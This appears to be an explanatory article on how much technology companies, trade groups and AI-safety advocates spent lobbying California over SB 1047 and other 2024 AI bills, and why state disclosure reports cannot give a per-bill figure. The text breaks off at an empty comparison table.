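# Technology-industry lobbying spending on California's 2024 AI bills

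## The 2024 AI bills and what California lobbying reports disclose

In 2024 California's Legislature considered dozens of bills to regulate artificial intelligence. The best known was SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have imposed safety requirements on companies that develop the largest AI models. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Technology companies and business groups lobbied against the bill, while AI-safety and advocacy groups lobbied for it.

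Public records do not show how much they spent to influence this bill or any of the year's other AI bills. Organisations that lobby the state must report their spending every quarter in Cal-Access, the California Secretary of State's public database of lobbying and campaign-finance filings, but they report only a total. California does not require a breakdown by bill, as the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2024) noted in its analysis of that summer's filings. Google's total for July to September, for example, covers both its lobbying on SB 1047 and a campaign against two journalism-funding bills, and most of the money went to that campaign.

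### SB 1047 and its path through the Legislature

The bill applied to "covered models", which the text archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) also counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in the spring of 2024 that no model of this size was public yet.

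Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown (halting the training and every copy under the developer's control), and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include tests for whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or harms of comparable severity. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Before release, the developer had to assess the model, keep the test results, and withhold the model if it still carried an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from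 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The bill also protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a body to plan CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster for researchers and startups.

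Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), a legislation tracker's record of roll calls, lists only two votes against it before August, one on the Senate floor and one in an Assembly committee.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
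| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, accepting the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Governor's decision | Veto |

Published counts of the last two votes on SB 1047 differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, the tally when the roll closed. Assembly members can add their votes later the same day by unanimous consent, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 28 August records seven late ayes and seven late noes, which makes 48–16. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives 49–15. His office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*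 gives the final Senate vote as 29–9, one aye short of the recorded figure.

SB 1047 changed considerably before it reached Newsom's desk in September. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill's page in the newsroom's legislative database, shows that an earlier version would have required developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division. Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, made removing the division one of its conditions for supporting the bill. The final version dropped the division and would instead have required developers to send a statement of compliance to the attorney general. It also dropped the April version's rules against price discrimination by cloud-computing companies. An organisation that lobbied on SB 1047 in April was therefore working on a rather different bill from the final one, and it may have wanted to change the bill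 more than to defeat it.

The April committee analysis on the same page lists nine formal opponents of the bill, all business or trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. No AI developer is on the list. By August, Meta, Microsoft and Google had all sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and more than 130 startup founders had signed a letter against it with the startup incubator Y Combinator. Who paid for lobbying in a given quarter depends partly on whether companies lobbied directly or through their associations.

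### The other AI bills

According to The Markup, no AI bill of 2024 drew more hostility from the industry than SB 1047, but other AI bills also drew lobbying.

- AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, aimed at discrimination by automated systems. Developers and users of automated decision tools would have had to assess their impact every year, and users would have had to tell people when such a tool helped decide something consequential about them. It did not become law.
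- SB 942, by Senator Becker, requires providers of generative AI to offer a tool for detecting content that their systems made. Newsom signed it on 19 September.
- AB 2013, by Assemblymember Irwin, requires developers to publish documentation of the data they used to train their systems. Newsom signed it on 28 September.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, counts 18 AI-related laws that California enacted in 2024, on subjects from election deepfakes to AI in health care. A large technology company could list several of these bills in one quarterly lobbying report, alongside others on privacy, tax or anything else that affected its business.

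### Inside a quarterly report

The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that issues the disclosure forms, explains the rules in two guides. One of them, the fact sheet *Lobbying* (2016), defines a lobbyist employer as a person or organisation, other than a lobbying firm, that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm to influence legislative or administrative action. An organisation that does neither must still report for any quarter in which it spends $5,000 or more to influence such action, for instance on newspaper advertisements urging readers to call their legislators. Lobbyist employers must file every quarter, even when they have no lobbying activity to report.

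Lobbying reports are due one month after the quarter ends, according to the California Secretary of State. The third quarter of 2024, July to September, included both houses' final votes and Newsom's veto, which came the day before the quarter ended. Complete figures for that quarter were not due until 31 October, a month after the veto. While Newsom was considering the bill, the available reports covered spending only through 30 June.

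The other guide, the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), includes a completed sample of the lobbyist employer's report for a fictional association of care providers. The association lists the bills and regulations it lobbied on, then the names of its in-house lobbyists, and then its payments in four categories.

| Category | What the filer puts there | Specimen amount |
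|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | Salaries and expenses, in proportion to time spent lobbying | $62,021.04 |
| Lobbying firms | Fees and expenses paid to each outside firm | $9,000.00 |
| Activity expenses | Meals, receptions, gifts and other benefits for officials | $12,616.80 |
| Other payments to influence | Overhead, advertising, public relations, research, events | $32,919.12 |
| Total | | $116,556.96 |

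Campaign contributions go in a separate part of the form and are not in the total.

Some of these amounts are estimates. Each filer estimates what share of a lobbyist's salary or of its office costs belongs to lobbying, and keeps a note of the method in its own files. In the manual's example, an employer counts 75% of a lobbyist's time as lobbying for three quarters of the year, based on the previous year's timesheets. A lobbying firm reports a fee in the quarter when the client pays it, so if a client paid its August bill in October, the firm would report the fee in the fourth quarter. Filers can also amend a report later, with no deadline.

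Companies report issue advertising, meaning advertising about a bill aimed at the public, under "other payments to influence." Before the third quarter of 2016, filers gave only a lump sum for this category and did not name the payees, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers* (2016). Now a company must itemise payments that reach $2,500 to one payee in a quarter, giving the payee's name and a code for the main purpose. Codes include A (advertising), P (public affairs, such as coalition building and grassroots campaigns) and R (research and polling). The code reflects the largest part of the payment, so a filer can enter all of a $100,000 advertising contract as advertising even if it includes $10,000 of strategic advice. Even so, the attachment listing these payments is the most informative part of the report for anyone studying 2024, because it separates spending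 on public campaigns from spending on direct lobbying, which is contact with officials or their staff by in-house lobbyists or hired firms.

The list of bills gives much less detail. A filer includes a bill if, during the quarter, its own people or its lobbying firm communicated directly with an official to influence the bill, or if the filer instructed them to. It leaves out bills that it only monitored. The entry is the same whether the filer made one phone call or held meetings all summer. In the specimen, each entry is only a number, such as "AB 12", and doesn't show whether the association supported or opposed the bill. The specimen lists five bills and one regulation and reports a total of $116,556.96. An equal split would be about $19,400 each, but the form gives no basis for that division or any other.

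Reports from lobbying firms sometimes narrow down which bills a client's money was spent on. In the manual's example, the association's outside firm reports the same $9,000 and lists three bills for that client, so that money did not go toward the other two. When an organisation lists only one bill for the whole quarter, the full amount can reasonably count as spending on that bill, as in the manual's sample report for a company that spent $14,506.04 and listed only AB 234. This method works for small groups with one cause, but not for a company the size of Google.

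Two more gaps make influence harder to assess. CalMatters (2025), analyzing the full year's filings, noted that California does not require disclosure of which offices or staff members met with lobbyists, or of which lobbyist worked on which bill. Officials' names do appear beside gifts and hospitality, such as a senator's $23.19 breakfast in the specimen, but a meeting without either produces no such entry. The total also combines lobbying of the Legislature, the governor and state agencies, so a third-quarter figure for 2024 does not separate spending on opposing SB 1047 in the Assembly in August from spending on urging Newsom to veto it in September.

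### Annual totals and double counting

Most of the totals that the press quotes for 2024 come from CalMatters, which added up each organisation's quarterly reports to get an annual figure, then added those figures together. It found that lobbying spending reached a record of about $540 million in 2024, up from $485 million in 2023. Nearly $168 million of the 2024 total came from the third quarter, as CalMatters had reported that autumn.

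These totals show very little about AI lobbying because they cover every interest that lobbied the state on any subject. Oil companies and utilities are among the largest spenders. PacifiCorp, an electricity company, reported more than $13.4 million for the year. According to CalMatters, it took no public position on any bill and was lobbying for a rate increase.

The sum is also too high because it includes some money twice. When a company pays a trade group to campaign on its behalf, the company reports the payment, and the trade group reports the same money when it spends it. Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association in 2024, which added $14 million to the statewide figure because both organisations reported it. CalMatters could not remove such duplicates because the data do not show whether a payee is another lobbyist employer or, for example, a media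 consultant. Each organisation's own total is unaffected, but adding a company's total to that of a trade group it pays counts the payment twice.

Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's rules, by contrast, a company's ordinary membership dues to a genuine trade association do not count as a payment to influence legislation. Section 18239.5 of the California Code of Regulations makes the association, not its members, the lobbyist employer. When an association lobbies with dues money, the spending appears once, under the association's name, and the report does not show which members supplied it. All nine of SB 1047's formal opponents in April 2024 were associations, so some of the money AI companies contributed to opposing the bill may not appear under their own names.

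## What technology companies and trade groups spent

Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025) ranked energy companies and trade groups as the state's largest lobbying spenders in 2024, followed by technology and health-care groups. Its total for the year, $545 million, is close to the roughly $540 million that CalMatters counted from the same state filings. Francesco Trebbi, an economist at UC Berkeley, told CalMatters that a total of this size was "kind of normal" for California. The state produces about 14% of US GDP, and its lobbying total is about 13% of federal lobbying spending.

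### The largest spenders

The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil trade group, reported spending more than $17.3 million in 2024, over twice its 2023 total. Among utilities, PacifiCorp reported $13.4 million and Pacific Gas & Electric nearly $3.6 million. Chevron reported about $3 million in the first quarter, according to KQED. Among labor groups, only the Service Employees International Union ($3.4 million) and the California Teachers Association ($3.1 million) passed $1 million for the year.

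Google joined this group because of its spending in a single quarter. By CalMatters' count, statewide lobbying spending rose by about $37 million, from about $131 million in the second quarter to nearly $168 million in the third. The petroleum association accounts for about $8.4 million of the increase. It lobbied on 25 bills in the regular session and on fuel-storage legislation in a special session that Newsom had called on gas prices. Google accounts for about $10.4 million. Two associations that Google paid account for roughly another $9.7 million, which is mostly the same money counted a second time. Google's payments therefore account for more than half of the increase, but about half of that contribution is double counting.

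### Google's third quarter

Google reported spending just over $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade. It had never before reported more than $1.3 million in a quarter, and it averaged about $261,000 in the first two quarters of 2024, according to CalMatters. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*, a republished CalMatters article, puts the company's state lobbying from 2005 to 2023 at $6.2 million. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) gives the same $10.7 million figure and connects it with Google's opposition to AB 886, a bill on paying for journalism.

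AB 886, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat, would have made large technology platforms either pay a fee or negotiate payments to California news outlets for using their work. The Assembly passed it in 2023, and Wicks then set it aside to negotiate with the industry. A separate bill by Senator Steve Glazer, an Orinda Democrat, would have charged the platforms a "mitigation fee" to fund newsrooms, which he estimated would raise $500 million a year. The Senate approved that bill in June 2024, so Google faced two live proposals entering the last months of the session.

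In August Wicks announced a deal instead, and both bills died. Google agreed to put $55 million over five years into a fund for local newsrooms and $70 million into an AI accelerator. It also agreed to continue $10 million in annual grants, which it had threatened to withdraw if AB 886 passed. The state would add $70 million to the newsroom fund over five years. Glazer, who did not support the deal, told CalMatters that Google's lobbying spending "was a reflection of the cheaper alternative." That is plausible, since Google could have owed tens of millions of dollars a year or more under AB 886 and spent less than $11 million on lobbying in the whole quarter.

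Most of that money went to two associations.

| Google's third-quarter report, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total | $10.70 million |
| Payment to the Computer & Communications Industry Association | $7.00 million |
| Payment to the California Taxpayers Association | $2.75 million |
| Remainder | $0.95 million |

Google reported the two payments as public affairs, a code that does not identify a bill. The payments can be connected to the Wicks and Glazer journalism bills because the associations used the money to run television and social media advertisements against them. Together, the associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting, nearly all their spending for the quarter, and most of it went to advertising firms based in Washington, D.C. Their budgets that summer were hundreds of times larger than in the spring.

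The remaining $0.95 million covered Google's other lobbying for the quarter. It was still 3.6 times the company's quarterly average from earlier in the year, an increase of roughly $700,000. Google listed more than 30 bills, including SB 1047, and also reported lobbying the governor's office and several state agencies. Some of the increase may have paid for work against SB 1047, but some may equally have paid for Google's own lobbyists to work on the journalism deal, or for the usual rush of bills at the end of a session.

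An upper limit on Google's reported SB 1047 spending from January through September 2024 is easier to estimate. Google spent about $520,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, and adding the $0.95 million brings its reported total to a little under $1.5 million, excluding the two payments. If the associations used Google's money only on the journalism bills, Google's reported spending on SB 1047 was some part of that total, probably a small one given how many other bills it listed.

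The Computer & Communications Industry Association also formally opposed SB 1047, and Google's report doesn't show whether the association used some of the $7 million against that bill. But CalMatters, which examined the associations' reports as well as Google's, describes only advertising against the journalism bills. The association reported nearly $7.4 million for all of 2024, so it had only about $400,000 from other sources for all its California lobbying that year, including any work on SB 1047.

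Senator Wiener, the author of SB 1047, also told CalMatters that Google's lobbying appeared to concentrate on the journalism legislation. He described Google as a leading public critic of SB 1047 but said it worked against the bill mostly outside the Capitol: "It was not a tidal wave of activity." A bill's author usually has little reason to play down the opposition, and Wiener was well placed to notice lobbying in the Legislature. He would have seen less of any contact between Google and the governor's office in September, after the bill had left the Legislature. Google did not answer CalMatters' questions about its lobbying.

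Later summaries do not separate spending on the AI bills from spending on the journalism bills. CalMatters' review of the full year attributed the third-quarter spending to a fight against "a media bill and AI regulations". A 2026 CalMatters article, republished as Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, reports that Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. Google lobbied on both subjects, but a reader could easily conclude that it spent millions on each. About 91% of the third-quarter total went to the two associations that advertised against the journalism bills, and neither article revises that breakdown. The $10 million is therefore a poor measure of what Google spent on AI legislation.

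### Other companies and trade groups

Amazon reported more than $918,000 for the third quarter, its highest quarterly total on record and three times its total for the same quarter of 2023. Meta reported nearly $366,000. Both companies would have had to pay under the journalism bills, and Meta had threatened to remove news from Facebook and Instagram if it had to pay for it. Like Google's total, theirs don't show how much was spent on the AI bills, and they are harder to break down because they lack large itemised payments like Google's.

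Meta also faced a bill from Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal that would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harms to children. Lobbying reports show that Meta, Snap and technology trade groups worked on the bill, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and raised the legal threshold, in amendments close to what Meta had recommended, and Lowenthal then shelved the bill. AB 2930, on discrimination by automated systems, also drew intense lobbying. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan withdrew it in the last hours of the session, after the Senate had cut it back severely. The money a technology company spent on lobbying in Sacramento that summer could have gone toward any of these bills.

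OpenAI lobbied California officials for the first time in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000 over the year, according to Piedmont Exedra. It initially took no public position on SB 1047, then opposed the bill in mid-August. Because the total covers all of OpenAI's reported lobbying in the state that year, its own reported spending on SB 1047 was at most $140,000, not including anything its trade associations spent.

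The table gives state lobbying totals for the main companies and groups involved. Each covers all the subjects on which the organisation lobbied.

| Organisation | Reported state lobbying | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.7 million, of which $9.75 million went to two associations | Third quarter of 2024 | CalMatters |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Nearly $7.4 million, of which $7 million came from Google | 2024 | CalMatters |
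| Amazon | More than $918,000 | Third quarter of 2024 | CalMatters |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 | Third quarter of 2024 | CalMatters |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | 2024 | Piedmont Exedra |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No exact figure found; below $300,000 | 2024 | Inferred from Piedmont Exedra |
| Microsoft | No figure found | 2024 | |
| TechNet | No figure found | 2024 | |
| Chamber of Progress | No figure found | 2024 | |
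| California Chamber of Commerce | No figure found | 2024 | |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, spent $300,000 on state lobbying in 2025, a record for the firm, so it must have spent less in 2024.

The rest of Google's spending, the quarterly figures for Amazon and Meta, and OpenAI's full-year spending add up to about $2.4 million. This total is rough because it leaves out what Amazon and Meta spent in the rest of the year. It is still much less than the $9.75 million Google gave the two associations, and it covers lobbying on dozens of bills.

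The missing figures for trade groups are a larger gap. TechNet's members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in *The Nation* that is sympathetic to the bill. TechNet opposed SB 1047 while some of its members were still asking for amendments or had taken no public position, so their dues may have helped pay for opposition they had not publicly joined. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on SB 1047 and preferred a national law, although it had written to lawmakers about the bill at length.

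The number of opponents grew much faster than the known spending. The list grew from nine trade associations in April to more than 150 organisations and individuals by the end of the session, Pluribus News reported, citing a Senate analysis. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one and included AI companies, venture capital firms, members of Congress and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. The count measures how widely opposition spread, but it is a poor guide to spending because joining such a list costs almost nothing.

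### Andreessen Horowitz and the Kinney hire

Lovely describes Andreessen Horowitz as the bill's most coordinated and intense opponent, but the firm's reported lobbying spending for all of 2024 was less than 3% of Google's for one quarter. If that description is right, reported spending can be a poor measure of how intensely a firm campaigned.

Part of that spending went to a lobbyist close to the governor. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece attacking the veto, identified the lobbyist as Jason Kinney. *Lies and deception*, an article that Lovely co-wrote about the firm's campaign, described the hire as one of Newsom's closest advisers. Both pieces come from critics of the firm, but they are consistent with a more neutral Politico article, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). It reported that opponents hired prominent lobbying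 firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom, but did not name them.

Kinney's connection to Newsom was already well known. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) reported that the website of Kinney's firm had advertised that he had advised Newsom for "nearly 14 years." The line disappeared in November 2020, days after Newsom drew national criticism for attending Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry, a Napa Valley restaurant. Capitol Weekly, which covers state politics, ranked Kinney 30th on its list of influential people in Sacramento and described his firm, Axiom Advisors, as one of the state's two or three highest-earning lobbying and consulting firms.

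Neither Transformer nor *Lies and deception* gives Kinney's fee. It would have been part of the firm's total for the year, and so below $300,000. The fee would be a poor measure of his influence, because a client who hires a friend of the governor may be paying for only a few conversations. California's reports also do not disclose whether Kinney spoke to Newsom about SB 1047.

### Campaigning outside the lobbying reports

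Much of the opposition from venture capital was public. On 19 June 2024 Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an edited podcast interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). He asked listeners in California to call their Assembly members and urge a no vote, and to argue against the bill online, where he said legislators were paying attention. The firm also published an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024), and its founders and partners argued against the bill in the press.

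Midha mainly objected that the bill regulated AI models instead of the people who misuse them. He argued that a threshold based on computing power would soon be out of date. He also thought the $100 million cost threshold was unclear, because developers would not know whether to count researchers' salaries, data or earlier training runs. A weaker claim in the interview was that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" serve any of the hazardous purposes the bill defined. *Lies and deception* points out that the bill at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and expressly distinguished this from full or practical certainty.

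Y Combinator joined the campaign two days after the podcast. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, reported that more than 140 AI startup founders had signed its letter to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. The Markup later put the number at more than 130. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter came together in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech". Bloomberg Law's *Y Combinator’s Lowe Fights for `Little Tech’ After Google Battle* (2024) credited Lowe, who was based in Washington, with organizing a pressure campaign in California. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition, started an online petition against the bill that week.

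The founders' letter warned that developers could go to jail if others misused their software. The claim came from the perjury provision that the bill still contained in June. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, not failing to foresee what a user will do. Wiener called the claim "completely and utterly untrue."

On 1 July Wiener replied to both firms in a public letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), in which he listed the letters, podcasts, social media posts and website they had used in their campaign. In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) answered that the bill would hinder investment and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Wiener also defended the bill in person at a Y Combinator event in July, where he faced questions from startup founders. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google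 Brain, made a surprise appearance at the event to attack the bill.

Most of this activity would add little to the spending shown in a lobbying report. Founders can sign a letter for free, a partner at an investment firm can record a podcast in an afternoon, and the firm pays nothing when listeners call their Assembly members. The firm also benefits from an audience it had already built for other reasons. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed SB 1047, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms had been able to activate a network of AI companies against the bill.

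Paid advertising can also be hard to trace to a particular bill. In July 2024 the journalist Shakeel Hashim reported that the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, had spent more than $150,000 on Facebook advertisements urging opposition to "anti-innovation" laws, which is more than OpenAI spent on state lobbying all year. The group would have had no reason to report the advertisements to the state if they did not address California legislation, even though Californians who saw them were hearing much the same argument that opponents were making against SB 1047.

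## What supporters of SB 1047 spent

No public figure has turned up for how much any of SB 1047's three sponsors spent lobbying the state of California in 2024. Figures exist for some other money on the supporters' side, including federal lobbying, one sponsor's annual budget and philanthropic grants. Critics cited the grants as evidence that a rich network was behind the bill, and supporters replied that the industry was far richer.

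### The three sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes or formally backs it, not the legislator who authors it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped craft the bill, according to Lovely's article in The American Prospect. Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, says in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the center drafted it "in all but name". Ball quotes the center's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, as saying that the center set up a separate fund because policymakers, including Wiener, had been asking for one that "could do more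 direct policy work." US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity can do, but gives a social-welfare organisation like the Action Fund much more freedom. The fund commissioned a statewide poll in May 2024, which found 77% support for the bill.

Encode Justice, a youth movement, supported the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author also backed the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its supporters, says that teenagers founded the group and expanded it over four years to about a thousand young people. Late in the campaign, the group also recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union.

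According to the same blog, Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit, contributed the idea of CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The nonprofit's director, Teri Olle, argued for the bill in the press. InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups, describes the nonprofit as a subsidiary of a larger organisation, so some of its spending could appear in another group's accounts.

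Any sponsor that hired a lobbyist, or passed the $5,000 quarterly threshold without one, would have had to file reports. FPPC's *Lobbyist Employers*, a list of 837 employers picked for audit from the 2023–2024 session, includes none of the three sponsors. It does include Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce, which all opposed SB 1047. Absence from the list doesn't show that a group didn't lobby, since the list also omits Google, Meta and OpenAI, which certainly did. The sponsors' reports, if they filed any, would be in Cal-Access.

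### Lobbying money, budgets and grants

Most of the available figures concern the Action Fund and its parent.

| Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| State lobbying by each of the three sponsors, 2024 | No figure found | Would include SB 1047 |
| Federal lobbying by the Action Fund, 2024 | $490,000 | Work in Washington |
| All Action Fund expenses, 2024 | $2.39 million | Federal and state policy work, research, events and running costs |
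| Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety, before SB 1047 | Nearly $10 million | The center's general work |

The $490,000 appears to be federal lobbying spending. The Action Fund registered to lobby in Washington in September 2023, and the amount is rounded like a federal figure. According to ProPublica, federal law requires lobbying payments to be reported only to the nearest $10,000, whereas the sample California reports give amounts to the cent. ProPublica also warns that some organisations include state lobbying in their federal reports, although it doesn't belong there. The $490,000 could therefore include a little lobbying in Sacramento, but nothing indicates how much.

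The fund's tax returns show its total spending. It started in July 2023, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists two employees, revenue of $718,870 and expenses of $139,139 for that year. For 2024, Siviq, a similar service, lists revenue of $3.58 million and expenses of $2.39 million. Spending therefore grew about 17-fold in the year of SB 1047. The bill probably explains part of that growth, but the fund was also barely running in 2023 and worked on federal policy as well. The fund could have spent at most $2.39 million on SB 1047 in 2024, or about $1.9 million after subtracting its federal lobbying, and that money also had to pay for everything else it did.

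Open Philanthropy's grants are less directly connected to the bill. They went to the research center, not its lobbying arm, and Ball's figure is the total the center had received by the time Wiener asked it for help. The grants are relevant to the bill's origins because they helped build an organisation with the expertise to advise a state senator, but they don't count as lobbying for SB 1047.

### The dispute over who was better funded

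Critics said the bill was a project of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement focuses on catastrophic risks from AI. Fortune reported that Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters connected to the movement with "EA just doing EA things." Some of the groups on the list had funding from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

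Ball argues that when legislators wanted to act on AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, almost all the policy groups ready to advise them came from this movement and were funded by it. In Washington, the groups' ideas soon had to compete with others, because the Senate held forums with more than 150 participants from industry, academia and elsewhere. Sacramento held no equivalent forums, so Wiener relied on the Center for AI Safety. Ball adds that Wiener already had ties to the movement through housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given around $5 million to groups that campaign for more homebuilding, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored a Wiener housing bill that became law in 2021.

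Ball's account of the bill's origins holds up well. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, mentions an acquaintance who explained AI risk to Wiener months before the bill existed. The housing grants are much weaker evidence, because they show only that Wiener and Open Philanthropy shared allies on an unrelated subject. Ball also overstates how isolated the supporters were when he writes that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", and Economic Security California Action, also a supporter, came from ordinary progressive politics.

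Ball also raised a possible conflict of interest. While working on the bill, Hendrycks co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill passed. He then announced he would divest. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave up at about $20 million, roughly eight times the Action Fund's total spending in 2024.

Supporters replied that the industry had far more money and more experienced lobbyists. Astral Codex Ten attributed the defeat to opponents who had been building political influence for decades, longer than the AI-safety side had existed. The industry clearly did have more resources overall. The Center for AI Policy, an AI-safety advocacy group, counted nearly $20 million of lobbying by Microsoft from 2023 onward and $1.13 million by OpenAI in 2024. Nearly all of OpenAI's spending must have been federal, since it reported less than $140,000 in California. OpenAI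 alone therefore spent more than twice as much in Washington as the Action Fund did.

The gap in California is harder to judge. The Action Fund's total 2024 budget was about 17 times what OpenAI spent on state lobbying and roughly eight times the most that Andreessen Horowitz could have spent. That budget covered more than lobbying, so the fund may still have spent less on SB 1047 than either company. The industry's large California totals come mainly from Google, Amazon and the trade associations, which also lobbied on many other issues.

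The claim about experience is partly right. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, and The American Prospect reported that Y Combinator formally lobbied in California for the first time that year. But newcomers with money can hire people who know the Capitol, and Y Combinator's and Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists both had close ties to Newsom. The bill's supporters also had some inside knowledge. Pluribus News noted that Landon Klein, who directed US policy at the Future of Life Institute, had worked for the Assembly privacy committee. That committee approved SB 1047 in June.

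### Unions, Elon Musk and Anthropic

SAG-AFTRA was the best-known union behind the bill. Astral Codex Ten interpreted the union's letter to the governor as mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, and saw more interest in catastrophic risk in a later open letter. In a passage the blog reprints, Ball said some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill anyway. No figure was found for the union's state lobbying spending in 2024, and a total would also cover every other bill the union worked on.

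Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August on X, which he owns, two days before the Assembly's final vote. Hendrycks, who also advised Musk's company xAI on safety, wrote in *Time* that he and Musk had discussed the bill a few days earlier. Pluribus News called the endorsement tepid, but supporters valued it because Musk was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Neither Pluribus News nor The American Prospect mentions any spending by Musk on the bill.

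Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047 after Wiener amended it, partly to address the company's objections. It wrote to Newsom that the new version was "substantially improved" and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. The American Prospect described the letter as just short of an endorsement. CalMatters reported that Anthropic sent its first lobbyists to Sacramento only in 2025, so the company obtained these changes before it had a lobbyist there. Its TechNet dues may have helped pay for the campaign against the bill.

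The supporters' finances have changed a good deal since. The three sponsors said in their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. Two of them, Encode Justice (by then called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, later sponsored SB 53, a bill on the most advanced models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the Secure AI Project as the third sponsor and Anthropic among the backers. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports on a nonprofit that has three affiliated political action committees and received $20 million from Anthropic. The $80 million is more than 30 times the Action Fund's expenses for 2024, but it is national political money and has no bearing on who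 spent more on SB 1047.

### Why the totals do not give a ratio

There are no figures for what opponents or supporters spent on SB 1047 specifically, so the ratio between them can't be calculated. Dividing the totals that do exist can give widely different ratios, depending on which totals are used.

| Opponent's figure | Supporters' figure | Opponent to supporters |
|---|---|---|
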